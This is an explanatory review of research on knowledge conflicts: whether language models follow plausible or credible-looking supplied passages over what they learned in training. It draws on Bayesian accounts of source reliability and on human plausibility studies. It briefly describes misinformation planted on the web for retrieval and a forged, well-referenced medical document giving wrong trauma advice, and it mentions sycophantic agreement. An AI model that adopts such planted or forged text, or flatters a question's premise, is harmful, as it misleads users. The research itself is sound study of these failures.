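# Do language models trust plausible text over what they already know?

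## What it means for a model to trust a passage over its own knowledge

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draw on two sources when it answers a question. One is the many facts it learned from text during training, which it can state without looking them up. The other is text supplied with the question, such as a web page from a search tool or a document the user uploads. Sometimes the two sources contradict each other. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and much of their work is about which source the model follows.

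*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example about the long grooves on Phobos, the larger of Mars's two moons. Suppose a model, asked how the grooves formed, answers that boulders from an asteroid impact carved them. The user then asks again and attaches a passage. One version of the passage attributes the grooves to the pull of Mars's gravity, and another to "a massive dance party held by the witch among tiny alien creatures".

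If a passage says a dance party made the grooves on Phobos, the language model should stick with boulders unless the user wants to know what the passage contains. A passage that credits gravity is harder to judge because it might be right. Planetary scientists have argued about the grooves since NASA's Mariner and Viking missions first glimpsed them in the 1970s. According to Brown University (2018), Lionel Wilson and Jim Head proposed that boulders carved the grooves as they bounced and rolled away from the impact that made the crater Stickney, while others took the grooves as signs that Mars's gravity is slowly tearing the moon apart. Agrusa and Michel (2026), in *Tidal disruptions of rubble piles*, still treat fractures from Mars's tidal stress as a possible cause. Herreros and Charnoz (2026), in *The dynamical surface of Phobos*, describe the origins of the moon's surface features as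 debated, and their model of the forces on its surface favours sliding debris as the explanation for the grooves on Stickney's eastern slope.

So a model that changed its answer from boulders to gravity after reading a sensible passage would have swapped one plausible hypothesis for another rather than been misled. The most useful reply would probably give both and point out that they disagree.

If plausibility decided the answer, the model would switch to gravity after reading the gravity passage but keep answering boulders after reading about the dance party. A model that adopted both stories would be copying whatever it read, regardless of plausibility. One question proves little, so experimenters run hundreds or thousands and compare how often the model gives the passage's answer when the passage is a *plausible contradiction* (gravity) and when it is an *implausible contradiction* (the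 dance party).

In these experiments, *trust* means only that the model gives the passage's answer. It doesn't refer to a feeling or to the model's stated opinion of the passage, which can differ from how the model responds when asked to use the passage. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave false professional documents to five recent models. In some cases, a model rated a document fully plausible when asked directly, then raised an objection when asked to use it.

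### Where the disagreement comes from

A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It is usually called "memory" for short. The *context* is the text supplied with the question. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey whose terms most later work borrows, includes in it the user's prompt, the conversation so far and any retrieved documents. Retrieved documents matter most in practice because of *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search step places documents in the context and the model answers from them. Developers use RAG partly to make up for outdated or invented facts in memory, so a model that always answered from memory when the documents disagreed would defeat the purpose.

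Xu and colleagues trace conflicts between context and memory to two main causes. The first is outdated training data. A model's parameters stay the same while facts change, so a newer document can contradict what the model learned. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), another survey, also identifies updated information as a common cause. The second is misinformation, including false text that someone plants on the web in the hope that a search step will retrieve it. Luo and colleagues add the ordinary case of a user who uploads a document with a mistake in it. The Phobos example fits none of these, because the experts disagree and training happened to leave the model on one side.

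A model should accept a passage that correctly updates its knowledge but reject a forged one. Xu and colleagues therefore oppose blind faithfulness to either the context or the model's memory. They also complain that the proposed remedies have contradictory goals, since some push models towards the context and others towards memory, regardless of why the two conflict. A model given one passage and one question often has no direct way to tell an update from a forgery. It can use only its stored knowledge and how the passage looks, so plausibility might affect which source it trusts.

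### Three kinds of conflict, and the trouble with "explicit"

Xu and colleagues classify knowledge conflicts by the source of the conflicting information. In a *context-memory conflict*, supplied text contradicts what the model learned, as in the Phobos case. In an *inter-context conflict*, two supplied passages contradict each other. For *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) collected 253 examples of inter-context conflicts from inconsistencies that Wikipedia editors had flagged. In one example, the passages differ on whether two or three monks know the secret recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse.

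In an *intra-memory conflict*, a model gives different answers to differently worded versions of the same question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to conflicting information in the training data. A model with such a conflict has no settled answer for a passage to contradict.

*ConflictBank* (2024), a large test collection, uses only two types of conflict, retrieved and embedded, where embedded conflicts are those within the model's memory. But later work still builds on the three-way division, including *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026).

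The word "explicit" is used less consistently, which causes confusion. Sun and colleagues write of "explicit knowledge conflict" when discussing a task that gives the model two contradictory passages. *MillStone* (2025), summarising the ConflictBank results, contrasts "explicit factual errors" with reasonable-seeming conflicts that lie close to what the model knows. There the word means something like "blatant", and a passage may contradict only the model's memory. Hou and colleagues call a contradiction between two passages explicit if it shows on the surface and implicit if a reader has to work it out. In one of their implicit cases, about how many people survived the sinking of the *Lusitania*, the reader has to subtract 1,195 from 1,959 to find the contradiction.

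Two plainer terms avoid this confusion. A *conflict with memory* occurs when a passage contradicts what the model would answer without it and nothing in the supplied text shows the disagreement. A *conflict on the page* occurs when two supplied passages contradict each other. A model given only the gravity passage would have to use its own knowledge to detect a conflict, but adding a boulder passage would let it find the conflict by comparing the two.

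One prompt can contain both conflicts, as that last example does. Adding the boulder passage makes the disagreement visible and also gives the model's own answer written support that it lacked before. If the model then follows the gravity passage less often, either change could be the reason.

### Plausible is not the same as credible, coherent or true

Sun and colleagues take the idea of a claim's *plausibility* from research on how people revise their understanding of science. They break it into two criteria: whether the claim fits real-world or common-sense knowledge, and whether it is consistent with basic logic. The claim about Mars's gravity meets both, but a plausible claim can still be false, and nobody yet knows whether this one is true.

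*Credibility* is a property of the passage and its presentation, including its style, references, format and the name at the top. Luo and colleagues give an example of a highly credible document that contains dangerous advice. An 18-year-old arrives at an emergency department with a stab wound to the chest, very low blood pressure, bulging neck veins and no audible heart sounds. The correct next step is pericardiocentesis, which drains the sac around the heart. The false document instead recommends thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs, in 581 words of calm, encyclopedic prose with numbered references to a trauma manual and a surgical journal.

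The same wrong advice also appears in a 120-word LinkedIn-style post. An experimenter can rewrite one claim in several formats to vary its credibility while keeping the claim the same. This doesn't fully separate credibility from content, because the longer version has room for extra arguments (it explains away the normal breath sounds, for instance) that might be persuasive themselves.

*Relevance* is how directly a passage bears on the question. An accurate, well-referenced article on how Phobos got its name doesn't help someone asking about its grooves. *Coherence* is whether the parts of a passage fit together. Early experimenters often made false passages by changing a single name in a real one, which can make the passage incoherent. For example, if "gravity" replaces "boulders" in one sentence of an article that goes on to describe how far the boulders rolled, the new claim is plausible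 but the passage no longer makes sense.

Researchers do not always distinguish between how plausible a passage's claim is, how credible the passage looks, and how well it argues. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models were highly receptive to evidence that contradicted their own knowledge, provided that it was "coherent and convincing". Any of the three properties could make a passage convincing, and the phrase does not specify which.

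A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that uses an easy cue in place of a check that would take too much effort or that nobody can carry out. "Believe what sounds plausible" is a heuristic that will be right often enough to be useful but wrong in predictable cases, probably including the stab-wound document. Saying that a language model uses this heuristic describes a pattern in its answers and does not imply that the model consults any such rule.

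### How researchers decide that a model knows something

Researchers can test whether a model trusts a passage over its memory only if the model already has an answer in memory. When they write that a model "believes" the boulder story, they mean that it reliably gives this answer without a passage. They have to check this for each model because, as Xu and colleagues point out, different models have learned different things.

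Failing to check what a model already knows can spoil an experiment. Hou and colleagues asked five models 48 of their questions without a passage. Graders marked 62.5% of the answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model, and 39.6% of those from GPT-4 as incorrect, which mostly means the model gave neither of the two answers found in Wikipedia. If such a model is then given one of the Wikipedia passages, it may follow the passage simply because it had no better answer.

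Sun and colleagues check a model's own knowledge by varying the wording of their prompts. They choose questions with at least two acceptable answers and present each answer to the model in several yes-or-no prompts. They keep a question only if the model accepts one answer every time and rejects the other. They also remove chance by having the model always output its most probable next word. They require the model to reject the rival answer because models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question asserts, which is known as sycophancy. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their filter reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

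Their own results suggest that some of these beliefs were shaky. In a later multiple-choice task, they told each model to ignore the supplied text and answer from its own beliefs. Even in the easiest condition, where the text agreed with the belief, OLMo2-7B, another small open model, picked the expected option and no other only 55.7% of the time. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI, did so 89.2% of the time. If a model expresses a belief when asked a yes-or-no question but not when given multiple choices, the belief is weak. The filter also left OLMo2-7B with 177 questions and GPT-5.2 with 7,250, so any comparison between the two models partly compares different sets of questions.

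Luo and colleagues rely on repetition instead. They sampled 150 questions in psychology, economics and health from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions, and an AI judge found that 142 had a wrong option that someone could build a believable false document around. Each of the five models then answered each question several times, with some randomness so that a lucky guess would be unlikely to repeat. They kept the 86 questions that every model answered correctly in at least 80% of trials. This threshold still allows one wrong answer in five, and because the prompt's wording never changed, the check could miss a model whose answer depends on the wording.

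More importantly, the two methods differ in what they require of the model's own answer. Luo and colleagues require it to be *correct*, so their conflicting documents are false by design. Sun and colleagues require it only to be *consistent*, and their plausible contradictions come from datasets where the rival answer has real support. Adopting the document's answer is therefore a mistake in the first study but may be quite reasonable in the second.

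### Three ways to measure trust

Once a question has passed such a check, the simplest measurement is to supply one contradicting passage and record whether the model answers from memory, from the passage, or with something else. How to interpret the answer depends heavily on the instructions. A model told to answer only from the passage is following instructions when it answers "gravity". If the user told it to ignore the passage, the same answer is a failure, and a more telling one, because the passage influenced the model despite the instruction.

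Another method supplies two conflicting passages and checks which one the model follows, though often it should favor neither. Hou and colleagues treat their paired Wikipedia passages as equally trustworthy, so a fully correct reply must give both answers and make clear that they conflict. A reply that gives only one answer, or gives both but prefers one, is partially correct. When simply told to answer from the context, the best of their five models, Llama-3-70B, gave a fully correct reply 10.4% of the time. A prompt that drew its attention to contradictions raised this to 43.8%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the figures show how readily a model can favor one answer when the text it is given supports two.

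The last measurement, *conflict detection*, is whether the model points out that the supplied text disagrees with what it knows. A model that follows the gravity passage may still add that many scientists favour boulders, which is much better for the user than following it without comment. Luo and colleagues look for such warnings both in the reply and in the reasoning trace, the working that many recent models write out before they answer. Chat products often hide this trace, so a warning that appears only there may never reach the user.

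Questions with more than one expected answer also need a scoring rule, and Sun and colleagues report two. *Exact match* counts a reply only if it names all the expected answers and no others. *F1* gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the named answers that were expected) and recall (the share of the expected answers that were named), a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. Suppose the expected reply on Phobos is "boulders and gravity". A model that names only boulders gets no credit under exact match and a fair amount under F1. A model that names only gravity gets the same scores, so neither score alone shows which side the model took.

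That limitation matters to the main dispute. Earlier work suggested that models favour text that seems plausible or credible. Sun and colleagues reported that this heuristic "does not strictly hold" when the conflict is explicit, a conclusion they based largely on scores on questions with two expected answers. The open questions are whether a model gives up its own answer more readily when the contradicting passage is plausible or looks credible, and whether it still does so when the contradiction is stated explicitly.

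## When plausibility is a good reason to believe a text

It is sensible to believe plausible text and doubt implausible text if three conditions hold. First, plausible claims must be true more often than implausible ones. Second, the reader must be able to tell plausible claims from implausible ones. Third, the text must not have been chosen for its plausibility, because a forger can make a falsehood sound as plausible as the truth.

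All of this applies to people as much as to language models, and most of the theory comes from philosophers and psychologists writing about people. Researchers have more recently asked whether models can judge plausibility at all, and the results so far are mixed.

### How far a plausible claim should move the reader

Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra (2016), in *Plausibility Judgments in Conceptual Change and Epistemic Cognition*, define plausibility as a judgement that an explanation might be true, which is much weaker than believing it. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, for whom a reader endorses a plausible claim only provisionally and withdraws that endorsement when a better-supported claim appears.

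Plausibility in this sense differs from probability. Boulders and gravity can both be highly plausible explanations of the grooves on Phobos, but they can't both be highly probable if only one is right. In the climate studies that Lombardi and colleagues review, people often rated two competing explanations as highly plausible. Rescher's rule for such conflicts is never to give up the more plausible claim for the less plausible one. Under this rule, a reader who finds a passage about Mars's gravity highly plausible should still reject it if boulders seem more plausible.

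Calculating how much a text should change a reader's belief requires numbers, so the example below replaces plausibility with the probability the reader would have given the claim before seeing the text.

Suppose the grooves have ten possible explanations, exactly one of which is right. A source is reliable with probability 0.8, in which case it states the right explanation. Otherwise, it picks one of the ten at random. The source names gravity, which the reader had given a 5% chance.

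If gravity is right, the source could have named it by being reliable (0.8) or by being unreliable and guessing it (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), which makes 0.82 in total. If gravity is wrong, only the guess is left, at 0.02. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, weights these two figures by what the reader thought beforehand:

- Gravity is right and the source names it: 0.05 × 0.82 = 0.041
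- Gravity is wrong and the source names it anyway: 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019

The source would name gravity with probability 0.041 + 0.019 = 0.060, and 0.041 of that comes from cases where gravity is right, so the reader's belief that gravity is right should rise from 5% to 0.041 / 0.060, or about 68%.

Suppose the same source names the dance party, to which the reader had given a generous 0.01% chance. The two products become 0.0001 × 0.82 = 0.000082 and 0.9999 × 0.02 = 0.019998. The reader's belief rises to only 0.000082 / 0.02008, or about 0.4%.

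The claim should also change how much the reader trusts the source. A reliable source would blame a dance party only if there had been one, so the probability that the source is reliable and says this is 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00008. Dividing by 0.02008 again gives the probability that the source is reliable given its claim, which is about 0.4%, down from 80%. The reader should conclude that the source was almost certainly guessing.

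| Chance given to the claim beforehand | Belief in the claim afterwards | Trust in the source afterwards (80% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 95% |
| 10% | 82% | 80% |
| 5% | 68% | 67% |
| 1% | 29% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Trust in the source stays at 80% if its claim had a 10% chance of being true, because an unreliable source would make the same claim 10% of the time by guessing. Trust rises if the claim was more likely than that and falls if it was less likely.

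The example is a simple version of a model that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. People seem to behave at least roughly as the model predicts. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for it when they tested how people revise their view of a source. When a source backed an unlikely hypothesis, participants at first rated it as less reliable. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, concluded that people use what a source says to judge its reliability, and also use its reliability to decide how much weight to give what it says.

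An unlikely claim can become believable when more sources make it. If a second, equally reliable and independent source also names gravity, belief rises to about 99% and trust in the first source recovers from 67% to 96%. Two such sources would raise belief in the dance party to only 14%, but a third would raise it to 87%. This works only if the sources are independent, so three web pages that copied the same story should count as one source.

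### Plausible to whom?

The result in that example depended mostly on the reader's starting estimates. Plausible claims will be true more often if those estimates are good, almost by definition, but the same arithmetic misleads a reader whose estimates are bad. A true claim that the reader had put at 0.01% would end up at 0.4%, just like the dance party.

Experts, too, have found true claims implausible. *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (Posner, Strike and colleagues, 1982), a paper on how students come to accept new scientific ideas, gives the example of physicists before the twentieth century. They were reluctant to accept what geologists said about the age of the world because no theory they had could explain how the sun had produced energy for so long. Their doubt was reasonable given what they knew, but it was mistaken. Lombardi and colleagues give more everyday examples. Young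 children often find it implausible that a solid table consists of moving molecules, and many people find it incredible that the Earth is farther from the sun during the northern summer.

So whether plausible claims are more often true depends partly on the reader. The rule fails where the reader's knowledge is mistaken or out of date, which is also where a good document would be most useful. A language model that learned an old fact in training is in the same position as the physicists if the document supplying the new one looks far-fetched. Most updates don't look far-fetched, though. The name of a new prime minister, for example, may be surprising but is still believable.

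A coherent passage, whose claims support one another, isn't automatically more trustworthy either. *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* describes results by Bovens and Hartmann and by the philosopher Erik Olsson. These results strongly suggest that no non-trivial probabilistic measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true, even with other things held equal. A detailed story illustrates the basic difficulty, since each detail may make the rest more believable but also adds one more thing that could be false.

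### When someone chose the text for its plausibility

The unreliable source in the example picked its answers at random. Suppose instead that an unreliable source deliberately misleads, by always naming gravity when gravity is wrong and never naming it when gravity is right. The reader still gives gravity a 5% chance beforehand, and the source still has an 80% chance of being reliable.

If gravity is the right answer, only a reliable source names it, so the probability that the source names gravity is 0.8. If gravity is wrong, only an unreliable source names it, and always does, so the probability is 0.2. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. The probability that gravity is right is now 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%.

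That is much lower than 68%, although the claim is just as plausible and the reader began with the same trust in the source. The source was 41 times as likely to name gravity if gravity was right as if it was wrong (0.82 against 0.02), but allowing for a deliberate deceiver reduces that to four times (0.8 against 0.2). Even a claim that the reader first gave a 50% chance would reach only 80%, instead of 98%.

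Plausibility can also become a warning sign. Imagine 100 documents, 80 true and 20 false, where 90% of the true ones sound plausible but only 30% of the false ones do. A reader who believes only the plausible documents accepts 72 true and 6 false ones, so 92% of what they believe is true. If forgers then polish every false document until it sounds plausible, the same reader accepts 72 true and 20 false ones. The share that is true falls to 78%, slightly below the 80% they would get by believing everything. The numbers are invented, but the same reversal happens whenever false documents sound plausible more often than true ones.

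Philosophers disagree about how to account for sources like this. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source reports at random, like the one that picked among ten explanations. Olsson's model allows for sources that are wrong more often than right, so a reader can learn to treat their support for a claim as evidence against it. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compared the two models in simulations and found surprising similarities and important differences. They argued that significant questions remain open about how people ought to update their beliefs.

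Trusting plausible text is a better policy in some experiments on language models than in others. It is bound to fail on Luo and colleagues' documents, which are false by design. It can succeed on the real disagreements that Sun and colleagues used, because nobody planted the rival answer to trick the model.

### Can language models tell what is plausible?

Language models learn by predicting words from their context, and researchers can combine a model's word probabilities into a score for a whole sentence. To test a model's sense of plausibility without asking it questions, they score two nearly identical sentences, one more plausible than the other, and check which scores higher.

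Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models on 1,215 pairs of sentences. In the paper's later version, the models ranged from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023). The models almost always preferred a possible event to an impossible one, such as a teacher buying a laptop over a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent, though still clearly better than chance, when both events were possible but one was unlikely, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. Surface features of the sentences also affected the scores, and the preferences carried over less well to sentences with the same meaning in different words.

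These results look fairly encouraging for the policy. A model that can rule out a laptop going shopping can presumably also rule out a dance party on Phobos. But *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) points out that when earlier researchers compared possible events with impossible ones, the possible event was usually also a typical one. A model could therefore pass these tests by recognising familiar events, without understanding what can and can't happen.

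So they compared odd but possible events with impossible ones. They also varied *semantic relatedness*, which is how closely a word's meaning is connected to the words around it. In their hardest comparison, the possible sentence ended with an unrelated word and the impossible one with a related word. For example, a car gets a parking ticket from an explorer, which is odd but possible, or from a brake, which is impossible.

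Michaelov and colleagues tested 35 models on 154 English sentence pairs, and also tested the ones trained on Mandarin on 57 Mandarin pairs. On the hardest comparison, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, which is no better than chance. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. The researchers also tested Pythia models in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using copies the developers had saved at many points during training. These models generally improved on the other comparisons as training went on but never rose above chance on the hardest one.

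Relatedness can pass for plausibility because the two usually go together. Sentences about parking tickets usually contain words like "driver", "street" and "warden", and the typical sentences in the study all ended with a related word. A model that favours related words will therefore be right most of the time and will look as though it understands events. The difference shows only when someone deliberately writes sentences in which relatedness and plausibility don't match. Human readers show a similar tendency. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read about a visit to an art museum that involved waiting in a long "line", "painting" or "toothbrush". The last two are both impossible, yet people's brains responded as if "painting" were more expected than "toothbrush".

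This matters for experiments that give a model a passage to read. The story of a dance party on Phobos is impossible, but it also mentions witches and tiny alien creatures, which rarely appear in articles about moons. A model might reject the story because those words don't fit the topic, without working out that the party couldn't have happened. A better test would make an impossible claim in the right vocabulary, for instance that the shadow of Mars carved the grooves on Phobos as it swept across the surface. Search tools make the problem worse because they select passages that match the question, so most of the text that reaches a model in retrieval-augmented generation is related to the topic whether or not it is true.

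The study has clear limits, most of which its authors state. It covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something that only a living one could do, and the sets of sentences are small. The models had no opportunity to reason, and they were *base models*, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. A current chat model would almost certainly say no if asked directly whether a brake can issue a parking ticket. But the results do show that the raw predictions underlying such an answer can favor the impossible event.

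### Plausible guesses about things that turned out to be true

In *PROBELM*, Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues (2024) tested models on a task closer to what a reader does with an unfamiliar claim. They collected facts that editors had added to Wikidata, a public database, after a model's training data ended. For each fact, they generated ten less plausible alternatives and had the model rank all eleven. For example, the Brazilian footballer Marcelo became a Spanish citizen on 26 July 2011. A model trained on data up to the day before couldn't have learned this. But if it had learned that he had played for a Spanish club since 2007 and that Brazilians could apply for citizenship after two years' residence, it should rank "Spanish" well above "Chinese" as his new citizenship.

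The ten models tested were small and are now old, with training data that ended between 2017 and 2023. Larger ones generally did better, though not in every family. Models did worse when their training data ended longer before the events, which fits the idea that a model's knowledge limits how well it can judge plausibility. But the models with the most accurate factual knowledge weren't necessarily the best at ranking plausible guesses, so knowing facts and judging what is likely given those facts seem to be somewhat different skills.

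PROBELM assumes that plausible claims are more often true, rather than testing whether they are. Yuan and colleagues treat whatever became true soon after the cut-off as the most plausible option, which can't be right every time, since unlikely things happen. They chose the less plausible options by counting how often two attributes occur together in Wikidata. For example, Brazilian and Spanish citizenship occur together much more often than Brazilian and Chinese. A model could therefore do well by tracking which attributes tend to occur together, much as it could in the parking-ticket case.

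The results of a more recent study are less encouraging. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, used a feature of Turkish grammar to create sentences with two possible readings, one only somewhat more plausible than the other. For example, in a sentence about a fashion model's bodyguard, the phrase "who ran away from reporters" could describe either the model or the bodyguard, but most people would guess the model.

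Karakaş analysed answers from 86 native speakers who read sentences of this kind, drawn from a set of 40, and said who had done what. Their answers shifted strongly towards the more plausible reading. Karakaş then gave three language models the same sentences and compared the probabilities they assigned to continuations that spelled out each reading. Plausibility had a weak or unstable effect on the models' preferences, and sometimes shifted them towards the less plausible reading.

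The paper's subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not", is much broader than this evidence supports. Two of the three language models were small and adapted to Turkish, and the third, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, was far from the strongest available in 2026. The people answered a question, whereas the study only compared the models' probabilities, a difference that Karakaş acknowledges. The models might also have failed because of the grammar rather than because of how they handle plausibility. Still, the result agrees with Kauf and colleagues' finding that models have more trouble with degrees of plausibility than with outright impossibility.

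Small differences in plausibility matter most in real conflicts between a passage and a model's memory. The documents people upload are far more likely to contain a wrong dose or an outdated statistic than an absurd claim, such as one about dance parties on Phobos, and detecting such errors takes the kind of fine judgement on which these models did worst. It is uncertain how far this finding extends to current chat models, because a model's probabilities can differ from its explicit judgements. Its behaviour can also differ from those judgements. For example, the models tested by Luo and colleagues challenged documents that they had rated fully plausible.

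### How people weigh a claim against its source

People aren't a perfect standard either. In *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, Wertgen and Richter (2020) gave German students short stories in which a character makes a factual claim. In one, Sandra takes her children to a planetarium. The story describes her as knowing either a lot about astronomy or almost nothing. She tells the children either that Jupiter is the biggest planet in the solar system or that the sun is.

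In the first experiment, 34 students rated the plausibility of such claims from 1 to 7. True claims averaged 5.36 and false ones 2.56, so what the students already knew mattered most. The source's expertise had a smaller effect. Students found true claims more plausible when they came from an expert, and false claims less plausible.

To see what happens between these extremes, Wertgen, Richter and Rouet (2021), in *The Role of Source Credibility in the Validation of Information*, added a middle category of somewhat implausible claims. These were common mistakes, which between 6% and 65% of people had given as answers in earlier tests of general knowledge. This time 99 people took part. The average ratings from both studies were:

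| Claim | Expert speaker | Non-expert speaker |
|---|---|---|
| True (2020) | 5.72 | 5.00 |
| Clearly false (2020) | 2.41 | 2.72 |
| True (2021) | 5.75 | 5.40 |
| Somewhat implausible (2021) | 3.69 | 3.54 |
| Clearly false (2021) | 1.96 | 2.30 |

The small gap in the middle category could easily be chance. Reading times showed a clearer pattern, but only in the sentence after the claim. After a somewhat implausible claim, people read this sentence faster if the speaker was an expert (2.61 seconds against 2.70), which suggests that the expertise had eased their doubts. After a clearly false claim, they read it more slowly if the speaker was an expert (2.76 seconds against 2.67). These differences are statistically significant but tiny, around a tenth of a second.

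Wertgen and colleagues explain the switch by saying that readers need a source's help only when their own knowledge can't settle the matter. If they can already tell that a claim is false, hearing it from an expert just makes the situation stranger. This would also reconcile the 2020 results with an earlier experiment by Foy and colleagues, in which a character at a party reports wolves in the yard, which is unlikely but which readers can't rule out. Readers read the claim faster when the character was sober than when the character was on drugs.

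The lower ratings for experts' false claims don't fit the Bayesian example. There, a more reliable source always raises belief in a claim by more, though the increase may be tiny if the claim is absurd. People may have been partly rating something besides the claim. The instructions in the 2021 study defined plausibility as how likely it is that a claim is true *or* that the situation described really took place. An astronomy enthusiast is unlikely to think the sun is a planet, so the low rating could reflect doubts about Sandra as well as her claim.

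As the example would predict, what speakers said affected how credible they seemed. Another 29 students in the 2020 study rated each speaker's credibility as a source on the topic. Experts averaged 4.65 and non-experts 3.30, while speakers who said something true averaged 5.02 and those who said something false 2.93. Whether the statement was true therefore made a bigger difference than the speaker's described expertise. This helps protect readers from being misled by impressive credentials, but only if they can spot the error.

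Readers often can't detect plausible falsehoods. Wertgen and colleagues also asked their participants whether each claim was true. They were right about 87% of the true claims and 94% of the clearly false ones, but only 63% of the somewhat implausible ones, where guessing would have scored 50%. The somewhat implausible claims were also false, and the researchers had chosen them because many people believe them.

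### What it takes to give up an old idea

Sun and colleagues take their definition of plausibility from a 1992 chapter in which George Posner and Kenneth Strike revised the theory of learning from their 1982 paper. Sun and colleagues summarize plausibility as a person's willingness to *consider* an alternative that is understandable, coherent, fairly simple and a workable solution. Considering an alternative is much less than adopting it, and this difference is important in the original theory.

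According to Posner and colleagues, four conditions normally have to hold before someone replaces a central idea. The person must be dissatisfied with the old idea, usually because it has failed to solve some problems. The new idea must be intelligible and seem plausible at the outset, and it should look fruitful, in that it opens up new lines of inquiry. Posner and colleagues describe initial plausibility as how well a person expects the new idea to fit with what he or she already thinks. An idea can be plausible because it matches the person's basic assumptions, other knowledge or past experience, because it suggests a picture of the world that seems right, or because it solves a problem the person knows about.

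They illustrated the theory with interviews about special relativity, Einstein's theory that measurements of time and length depend on how the observer is moving. Students on an introductory college physics course could usually follow its two basic principles but found the consequences harder to accept. One student and a tutor each found a way to take in the new claim while keeping the old belief. The student read an explanation of why two clocks would show different times and still insisted that time runs at the same rate everywhere. She decided that the strange results didn't "really mean all that much" and compared them to potential energy, whose value depends on where one chooses to put zero. The tutor accepted that moving rods look shorter but felt that they hadn't really changed.

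Another student reluctantly accepted Einstein's theory. "What can you do?" he said. He found the theory as odd as the others did, but he had learned that short-lived particles called mesons last much longer than Newton's physics allows, and that Einstein's theory predicts their lifetime correctly.

Sun and colleagues' two criteria, fit with general knowledge and consistency with logic, cover only how well a claim agrees with what people already think. They leave out whether the claim solves a problem and whether the reader has any reason to be unhappy with the old answer. The gravity passage is plausible by these criteria, but it need not count against the original answer, boulders. On Posner and Strike's theory, a reader could consistently find the passage entirely plausible and still keep that answer. Rescher's rule also allows this, as long as boulders remain the more plausible answer.

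However, the theory's standard may be too strict for ordinary questions. Posner and colleagues were writing about ideas that organise a person's whole understanding of a subject, such as absolute time. Someone who switches from boulders to gravity has to rethink very little else, so a decent passage from a decent source might reasonably be enough, as it was in the example where belief rose from 5% to 68%.

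## Whether models favour credible style and named sources

Readers who can't judge a claim from their own knowledge can still consider how it is written and who is making it. A passage that says Mars's gravity caused the grooves on Phobos might cite astronomy journals or carry a space agency's name. Either could reasonably make the same claim easier to believe.

To find out whether language models respond to such cues, researchers usually give a model two conflicting texts or answers and record which one it picks. Most try to prevent the model's own knowledge from affecting the choice, for instance by inventing the facts. The results appear to conflict. Adding scientific references to web pages did not make them more convincing in a test of 2023 models, but fake references pulled models towards wrong answers in 2026.

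### Real web pages that disagree

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built their test from questions to which web pages give conflicting answers, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. GPT-4 wrote the questions, all of them yes-or-no. The researchers turned each question into two statements, one for each answer, searched Google for each statement, and took the top 20 results. They kept a page only if two models agreed on which side it took. From each page they used the 512-token passage (tokens are words or pieces of words) that best matched the question, leaving out the web address, date and headings.

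They call the collection ConflictingQA. They filtered it separately for each model they tested, so its size varies. The version for Llama-2 Chat, an open model from Meta, has 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

In each trial, a model read one paragraph for Yes and one for No, then had to answer with a single word. A paragraph's *win-rate* is how often the model sided with it:

win-rate of a Yes paragraph = trials in which the model answered Yes ÷ all trials against No paragraphs

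Suppose a page that links aspartame to cancer is paired with each of six pages that deny the link. The order of two texts can affect a model's answer, so the model sees each pair in both orders, which makes 12 trials. If it answers Yes in nine of them, the page has a win-rate of 75%. Wan and colleagues counted only paragraphs that had been paired with at least five opposing paragraphs.

A paragraph's reading level and variety of vocabulary made no difference to its win-rate, and positive tone made little. Relevance, measured as the similarity between the paragraph and the question, correlated strongly with win-rate in four of the five models. The exception was GPT-4, the strongest of the five, but its result came from only 38 paragraphs, compared with at least 242 for each of the other models.

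A correlation can't show that relevance caused the wins, so the researchers also edited the Yes paragraphs and measured the change. Claude Instant, an early model from Anthropic, did most of the editing. Six edits changed the style. They added scientific references, background information, or the name and phone number of an invented author, or made the text sound more confident, technical or objective. Four other edits were meant to make the text more relevant. The simplest added an opening sentence that described the text as being about the question, followed by the question itself. As a control, the researchers added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

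The relevance edits raised win-rates substantially. The style edits tended to lower win-rates or leave them unchanged, even when they added scientific references or made the tone more objective, which people tend to take as signs of quality.

### How far the web-page result goes

The announcement at the top of the page is the cleanest of these edits, because it adds no evidence and leaves the rest of the page unchanged. Another "relevance" edit added a sentence that stated the page's answer outright, which may be why it worked.

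Some of the style edits may have weakened the page's claims. In one example, the original says that a desk phone is "probably more secure than a cell phone", while the objective version says only that landlines "may offer more secure communication". If a page like that wins less often, the cause could be the weaker claim rather than the neutral tone.

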